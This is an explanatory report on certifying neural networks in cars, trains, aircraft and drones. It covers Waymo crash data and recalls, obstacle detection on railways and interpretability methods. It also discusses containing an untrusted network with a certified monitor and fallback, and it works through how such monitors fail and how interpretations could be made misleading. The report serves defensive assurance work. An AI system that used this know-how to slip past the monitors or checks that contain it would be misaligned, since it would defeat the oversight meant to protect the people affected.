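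The public discussion has been about speed, the system's name, the driver's responsibility and test results, none of which requires any knowledge of the network. The RDW has not published an account of how the network makes decisions, though it may have examined more than it has reported, since approval files are confidential. The speed cap suits a black box because anyone with a speedometer can check it. A requirement to slow down near children who may run out matters more, but it is much harder to write as a test.

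### Crash rates of driverless taxis

If authorities judge a car by how it performs, crash data become the main evidence. Waymo has the most, and its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million miles with human crash rates in the same cities. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability insurance claims instead.

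| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human crashes on similar roads in the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian |
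| Waymo's own updates | 127 million | Much the same method | About 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 80% fewer with any injury |

The reductions are large, and two different kinds of data show them. Outsiders can check many of Waymo's crashes because NHTSA publishes the reports. This is much better evidence than any aviation authority has for a learned system, and it would be hard to explain away entirely.

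Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers still has limits. Waymo chooses the streets, avoids some weather, and has staff who can advise a car remotely. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Deaths are too rare to compare, since showing a death rate below the American average would take more than 200 million miles even if nobody died. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so the results may not hold for the newest one, which the next passenger will use.

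The comparison group is a bigger problem for regulators because it includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, whereas the UN standard is a competent and careful driver. Waymo's researchers compared its system with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulations of 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes. The model avoided 10 of the collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's system avoided 12 (75%), but 16 situations are far too few to establish which is safer.

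Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who are independent of Waymo, found less uniform results in crash records for vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. These vehicles generally did better than human drivers in similar conditions, but their odds of a crash were about five times higher at dawn or dusk and nearly twice as high when turning. The study does not contradict Waymo's figures, because it pooled several kinds of system and its crash records lacked the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its results are still a reason to examine low light and turns separately.

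### A recall for a mistaken prediction

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck that faced backwards and was angled across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks stayed pointed in different directions. It updated its cars over the following weeks and recalled the software in all 444 of them.

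Waymo did not name the component responsible, but its researchers have published research on neural networks that predict how other road users will move, so the error was probably learned. Most vehicles travel in roughly the direction they face, and a network trained on ordinary traffic would learn to expect that. Two cars made the same mistake within minutes of each other because they ran the same software. Engineers could describe what triggered the error and test the repair without explaining the weights. Finding out which other unusual vehicles the network misjudges would be much harder.

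A 2022 recall of Tesla's software had a more definite end. Programmers had written a function that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs, depending on speed and nearby traffic. When regulators objected, Tesla switched the function off. The company did not need to search for similar behaviour, because it had chosen this behaviour and knew which function produced it.

Repairs to learned behaviour can be less certain. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 cases and complained that they continued after an earlier software update. Waymo has not published enough to show whether a neural network was at fault.

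### Trials on the railways

Driverless metros have run since the early 1980s, and the mining company Rio Tinto has hauled iron ore across Western Australia in driverless trains since 2018. These systems rely on conventional control software and on barriers, fences or remote routes to keep people off the track. Neural networks become attractive when a driverless train has to detect obstacles on an open line.

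In Hamburg, Deutsche Bahn and Siemens fitted a commuter train with cameras, radar and laser scanners to detect obstacles and locate the train. SNCF, the French national railway, has worked with industrial partners on trains that read lineside signals by camera, and French researchers have published more than 100,000 labelled images of signals for training such systems. In the Netherlands, Alstom demonstrated a shunting locomotive that could move wagons and stop for obstacles by itself. In these trials, people remained responsible for safety, so the learned detectors did not have to meet a safety integrity level.

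There appears to be no public record of an assessor giving a safety integrity level to a learned obstacle or signal detector. A certificate for the computer that runs a network would not count, because it would not cover what the network has learned. The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from 2022 to 2024 and included two inspection companies, worked on methods for building a safety case for a driverless regional train. Assessors can use these methods, but the project did not provide an approval.

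EU railway law lets developers show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the new system with an existing one, or calculating the risk. Following codes of practice is difficult because EN 50716 grades machine learning as "not recommended". The obvious comparison is with a train driver, but nobody has good figures for how often drivers overlook obstacles in different conditions. Developers who calculate the risk must show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour where a failure could directly cause a catastrophe.

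Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) tried such a calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* ("GoA 4" means running without staff). Their design for slow freight trains has three modules of two channels each and combines neural networks with conventional image processing. They found that the rate of dangerous failures could be acceptable in some settings, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main assumption is that the modules fail independently, which a developer would have to support with evidence.

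### Why rail lags behind roads

Detection is harder for trains than for cars because trains take much longer to stop. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.9 m/s² needs about 1,100 metres to stop, while a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres of braking. At 1,100 metres, a person half a metre wide covers fewer than two pixels of a 4,000-pixel-wide image that spans 60 degrees. A longer lens helps on straight track but not where a bend blocks the view. Human drivers often cannot stop in time either, which is why railways depend on fences and level crossings.

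Railways also have less to gain from neural networks than road vehicles do. Conventional signalling already keeps trains apart at the strictest integrity level, and modern systems send the signal to the cab by radio. A camera that reads lineside signals would compete with a method that assessors already accept. Road vehicles have no equivalent system that could replace the driver's vision, so their makers have a stronger reason to use networks despite the uncertainty.

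The law also matters. An American taxi company can put cars on the road, gather data over millions of miles and recall the software when something goes wrong. A European railway needs an assessor's report and an authority's permission before passengers board, so it cannot use public service to collect the evidence for its first approval. Railways also have far fewer vehicles than roads, and a collision with a full train could kill many more people than one with a taxi.

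Shunting yards avoid some of these obstacles. A locomotive at 10 km/h that brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², stops in about eight metres, and the railway controls who enters the yard. A learned detector's task there would be closer to that of one in a slow car, and the railway could keep a conventional sensor alongside it as a check.

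## What an equivalent standard for learned systems would require

A standard for neural networks can require evidence that serves the same purposes as DO-178C's documents, though it cannot require the documents themselves. Under DO-178C, requirements record what people want, traces show why each part exists, structural coverage exposes behaviour that nobody asked for, and review gives a second person a chance to find mistakes.

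### Counterparts for the four kinds of evidence

A network's developers can write down the performance they need and the operating conditions, and a reviewer can read both. The rest of the requirement is in the labelled examples, each of which records what someone wanted in one case but not why. A reviewer will ask about an empty section in a requirements document, but can easily miss that a set of images has no night scenes. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation to the FAA, lists as an open question whether engineers can extract a usable specification from a dataset.

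Even an exact specification depends on assumptions. The collision-avoidance tables give a right answer for every grid point, but Zietsman points out that they assume perfect sensors, cooperative intruders and limits on how aircraft manoeuvre. If an intruder does not cooperate, a network that matches the tables perfectly may still give bad advice. An equivalent standard would require developers to list such assumptions and explain how to tell when one no longer holds.

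Engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement, but they can sometimes trace an answer to training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys methods that estimate how much each example influenced an answer. Suppose the low-altitude warning network stays silent on a gentle approach with the wheels up. Such a method might return dozens of gentle approaches with the wheels down, all labelled "stay silent", and none with the wheels up. That would explain the fault and suggest how to fix it. But the engineer has to find the wrong answer first, whereas a reviewer with trace data can find an unexplained line of code without running the program.

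Structural coverage works because engineers can compare the requirements with the code, which is a separate record. For a network, developers check whether the test data cover a list of conditions, such as weather and time of day. The same people usually write that list and the requirements, so a condition they forgot is missing from both. Recordings from other operators' aircraft would make a better comparison. An engineer could search them for scenes that fit no entry on the list and ask whether a requirement should cover each one. The search could find forgotten conditions, but it would miss cases where the network responds oddly to a condition already on the list.

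Reviewers can check the labels in a training set but not the weights of the trained network, because nobody can tell by looking at a weight whether it is wrong. Two people who check the same labels independently can also estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 40 wrong labels, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 60% of the 40 errors the first one found. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, there are about 50 in total, and the two have found 46 of them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same difficult images.

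Reviewers may also overestimate how well they understand a system. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) cites research showing that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes a method, which he describes as work in progress, in which each person involved in a safety decision writes down what they understand and the project justifies why that is enough. An assessor of the warning network could then write that she understands the data, the tests and the safeguards but not the weights, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept that.

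### Judging a system only by its behaviour

The simplest standard would require the same evidence about a network's behaviour as about a program's. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace took this position at the conference that Evans covered. He said his company checks what a feature does and how it affects safety, whatever technology engineers used to build it. The manufacturers' association takes a similar view.

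The best argument for this standard is that a system harms people through what it does, so two systems that give the same output for every input are equally safe. Some networks can meet the standard in full, because a computer can check their output for every possible input against the correct one. American law also seems to leave room for it. Jon Damush of uAvionix called the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" a skeleton key in the regulations, because it lets the FAA accept new kinds of evidence.

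Authorities already approve physical parts largely on samples and tests. According to Neogi, engineers can draw broad conclusions from a few tests of a physical part because physical properties change smoothly. A metal bracket that holds at 900 and 1,000 kilograms will almost certainly hold at 950, but a network that recognises a runway in two similar images may miss it in a third.

A bigger objection is that the same test results justify less confidence in a network than in a program. If both pass 3,000 independent tests, the developer of each can claim with 95% confidence a failure rate below one in a thousand. But reviewers have also read the program, so any remaining fault must have escaped both the tests and the reviewers. To treat the two equally, an authority would have to ignore the review or require more tests of the network. Nobody seems to have established how many extra tests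 would give as much confidence as a design review. Without that figure, a standard based only on behaviour would be less strict than today's for software at level C and above, except where testing or a proof covers every input.

### Requiring a mechanism that people can read

The pilots' association wants systems whose processing people can follow. Developers could achieve this by training a model that is readable from the start. A decision tree, for example, learns a series of yes-or-no questions from labelled data. Trained on recordings that lack gentle wheels-up approaches, it might produce this:

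```
if height < 498 feet and descent > 1,520 feet per minute:
    sound the warning
otherwise:
    stay silent
```

A reviewer would see at once that the landing gear is missing, even if every test had passed. No other kind of evidence lets someone find a fault this way before anyone has thought of the situation that triggers it. The developer could also write a requirement for each threshold and treat the tree as ordinary code.

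Readable models work badly where developers most want to use machine learning. Jean-Guillaume Durand told the same conference that only three functions in the automation of Joby Aviation, an air-taxi developer, rely on machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. A decision tree for detecting obstacles in images would branch on the brightness of individual pixels, and nobody could match those branches to a requirement.

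The alternative is to analyse a network after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a network produce its behaviour, and how. The field has had successes, such as the finding more than ten years ago that the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now commonly train an extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate each layer's activity into simpler "features". Barez and colleagues list several problems with this method. One feature may split into several, some features never become active, and repeating the training from a different random start can produce different features. Two certification engineers could therefore produce different lists of parts for the same network.

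Researchers have recently made striking but partial progress in explaining how language models work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it first identified Texas and then Austin. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Later that year, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero, and isolated the few parts that determine whether a model closes a quotation with a single or a double mark. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability.

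An explanation can also be wrong. Many of these methods replace part of the network with a readable substitute, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that such substitutes are fragile, which an attacker could exploit to make an interpretation misleading. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, found that nobody had yet used mechanistic interpretability in medicine, where explanations would also be valuable.

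For certification, the gaps in an explanation matter more than how much it covers. Suppose an account of a runway detector explains 99% of its answers. At ten images a second, that leaves 360 unexplained answers an hour, and an unintended function could be behind any of them. Bloomfield adopts the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that an account can leave things out and still be "true enough" for its purpose. This is reasonable when an engineer wants to understand a fault that has already appeared, but when the purpose is to rule out behaviour that nobody asked for, that behaviour could be in the part left out.

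*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits (small parts of a network that drive a particular behaviour) with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs. If an engineer could prove that a circuit gives the same answer as the whole network for every input in service, the remaining units could not cause harm on their own. That would support innocuity, the hardest of the Overarching Properties to show. But the engineer would still have to understand the circuit, and for image networks, verifiers can usually prove properties only over tiny regions of input.

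Conventional software can be poorly understood too. Bloomfield reports that four US government bodies have described a "software understanding gap". For decades, investment in producing software has outpaced investment in understanding it, and operators often cannot verify the systems they depend on.

### Containing the network with certified software

A developer can also leave the network unexplained and limit what it can do. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, favour this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that critical components need near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They would therefore treat the network as untrusted and guard it with simpler software, ideally assured by conventional methods.

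One version of this design is called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its three parts: a learned controller, a monitor and a simple verified controller that takes over. The simple controller does not have to do the learned controller's job. It only has to keep the system safe. For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, engineers would build it like this:

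1. They define the limit in terms that ordinary instruments can measure, such as the distance to the boundary.
2. They choose a fallback, such as braking and hovering, and develop it as conventional software.
3. They calculate how much room the fallback needs from any speed.
4. In flight, the monitor repeatedly compares that figure with the room left. It ignores how the network chose its course.
5. When the two are equal, the monitor disconnects the network and starts the fallback.

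The third step might use this formula:

```
room needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error
```

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, braking of 4 m/s² and a position error of 5 metres, the room needed is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. A reviewer can check where each number comes from, and the developer can retrain the network without changing the monitor. The strongest argument for containment is that the evidence that matters is about the monitor, which is software that existing standards already cover.

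The calculation depends on its assumptions. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone travels 110 metres after the monitor acts and stops about 45 metres outside the boundary. Engineers could assume the weaker braking at all times, but the monitor would then take control 115 metres from the boundary, even on calm days.

Engineers have flown a more refined version on a modified F-16 (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). The software continually predicts where the aircraft would go if a backup manoeuvre began now. The pilot has full control while that path stays within the limits and ends in a steady state such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup's commands with the pilot's, until the backup has complete control. In 14 tests over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, position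 and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them.

In the flights, the system supervised a human pilot rather than a network, although the design would work for either. Fourteen successes alone would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%, with 95% confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematical guarantee, which depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft flies.

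A monitor does not remove every risk, because the fallback it triggers can itself cause an accident. Suppose a network heads for a dangerous state once every 1,000 hours. The monitor misses one in a million of these cases and raises a false alarm once every 100 hours, and the fallback causes an accident once in every 10,000 uses.

| Cause of the accident | Calculation | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
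| The monitor misses a real danger | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The fallback goes wrong after a real danger | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| The fallback goes wrong after a false alarm | 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

In this example, the monitor meets aviation's strictest figure, but the whole system is about a thousand times worse. False alarms do the most damage, and making the monitor less sensitive to avoid them will usually make it miss more real dangers.

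### Functions without a simple check or a safe fallback

A monitor, like the safety bag in rail, is of little use if it needs another neural network to find out what is happening. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that a system needs a model of its surroundings to calculate a safe action. They argue that nobody can assure the model's accuracy if learned perception builds it. A monitor could then calculate correctly from a model that wrongly shows an empty road.

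Sometimes checking an answer takes the same work as producing it. To catch a missed low-altitude warning, a monitor would have to work out when the warning is due, so it would contain the three-condition program and make the network unnecessary. Containment is much more useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a conventional program can check that a proposed route avoids all known terrain more easily than it can find the best route.

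Other systems have no action that is always safe. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and its pilots may have no time to take over just before touchdown. A car can stop, but not safely everywhere. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), general-purpose robots have no universally safe way to stop. For example, a robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed leaves the patient at risk.

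Neogi recommends that aviation begin with functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the answer and a way to correct a wrong one. These conditions exclude many of the functions developers most want networks for.

### Matching the evidence to the function

None of the three standards suits every function, so an equivalent standard would have to combine them.

| Function | Evidence about behaviour | Readable mechanism | Containment |
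|---|---|---|---|
| Low-altitude warning | A computer can test every input | A decision tree would do | The monitor would duplicate the function |
| Collision avoidance from a table | A computer can test every grid point | No complete account | Stored corrections replace the network's known errors |
| Cruise-altitude advice | Engineers can compare answers with the original algorithm | Not needed at level D | The pilot can reject the advice |
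| Steering a drone inside a boundary | Tests and simulations | No complete account | A conventional program can check position and make the drone hover |
| Detecting a runway by camera | Statistics from labelled images | Partial explanations | Needs a different source of information |

Christensen and colleagues cite a literature review that reached a similar conclusion. It found that no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality, and that proofs, monitors and limits on a system's architecture each met only some certification objectives.

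The standard could therefore let developers choose their methods but require them to say which evidence replaces requirements, traces, coverage and review. For the drone, the monitor can replace the search for unintended functions only for behaviour that takes the drone across the boundary. It would not stop the drone from flying into a tree inside the boundary. For the runway detector at level A, no available combination of evidence replaces that search, so a standard as demanding as DO-178C would have to reject the detector for now.

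### Large language models

A large language model responds to whatever people type and increasingly takes actions on computers. When it is used as a general assistant, its developers cannot write complete requirements for it or define a bounded set of inputs. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe correctness in such uses as "I know it when I see it".

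Containment still works for some actions. A conventional program can stop a travel-booking model from spending more than $500, but it cannot tell whether a hotel suits the traveller.

Developers publish system cards, which report tests of a model's abilities, its potential for harm and its safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, and there is no complete list of requirements to check them against for omissions. Researchers have also proposed safety cases, like those UL 4600 requires for vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby want policymakers to encourage such cases for each deployed system, including its external checks, not just for the model. A safety case for the booking assistant could at least name the harms the assistant must prevent.

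Zietsman accepts that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to requirements the way engineers trace code. He proposes applying aviation's principles to the written instructions that govern the model, such as the standing instructions a company gives its AI assistant. These instructions should define success, set limits, and specify how people will check the results and when the instructions need another review.

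Zietsman had AI models score 34 instruction files on seven such criteria. All but two scored below 3.5 out of seven, and none specified when it would need another review. Zietsman designed the scale himself and acknowledges the circularity, so the scores are weak evidence of a safety problem. Nobody has shown that files with higher scores lead to fewer failures.

Better instructions would give reviewers something to read and criticise, but Zietsman concedes that even complete instructions cannot constrain what a model does. In aviation terms, his proposal improves the requirements but provides no way to trace them to the model's behaviour.
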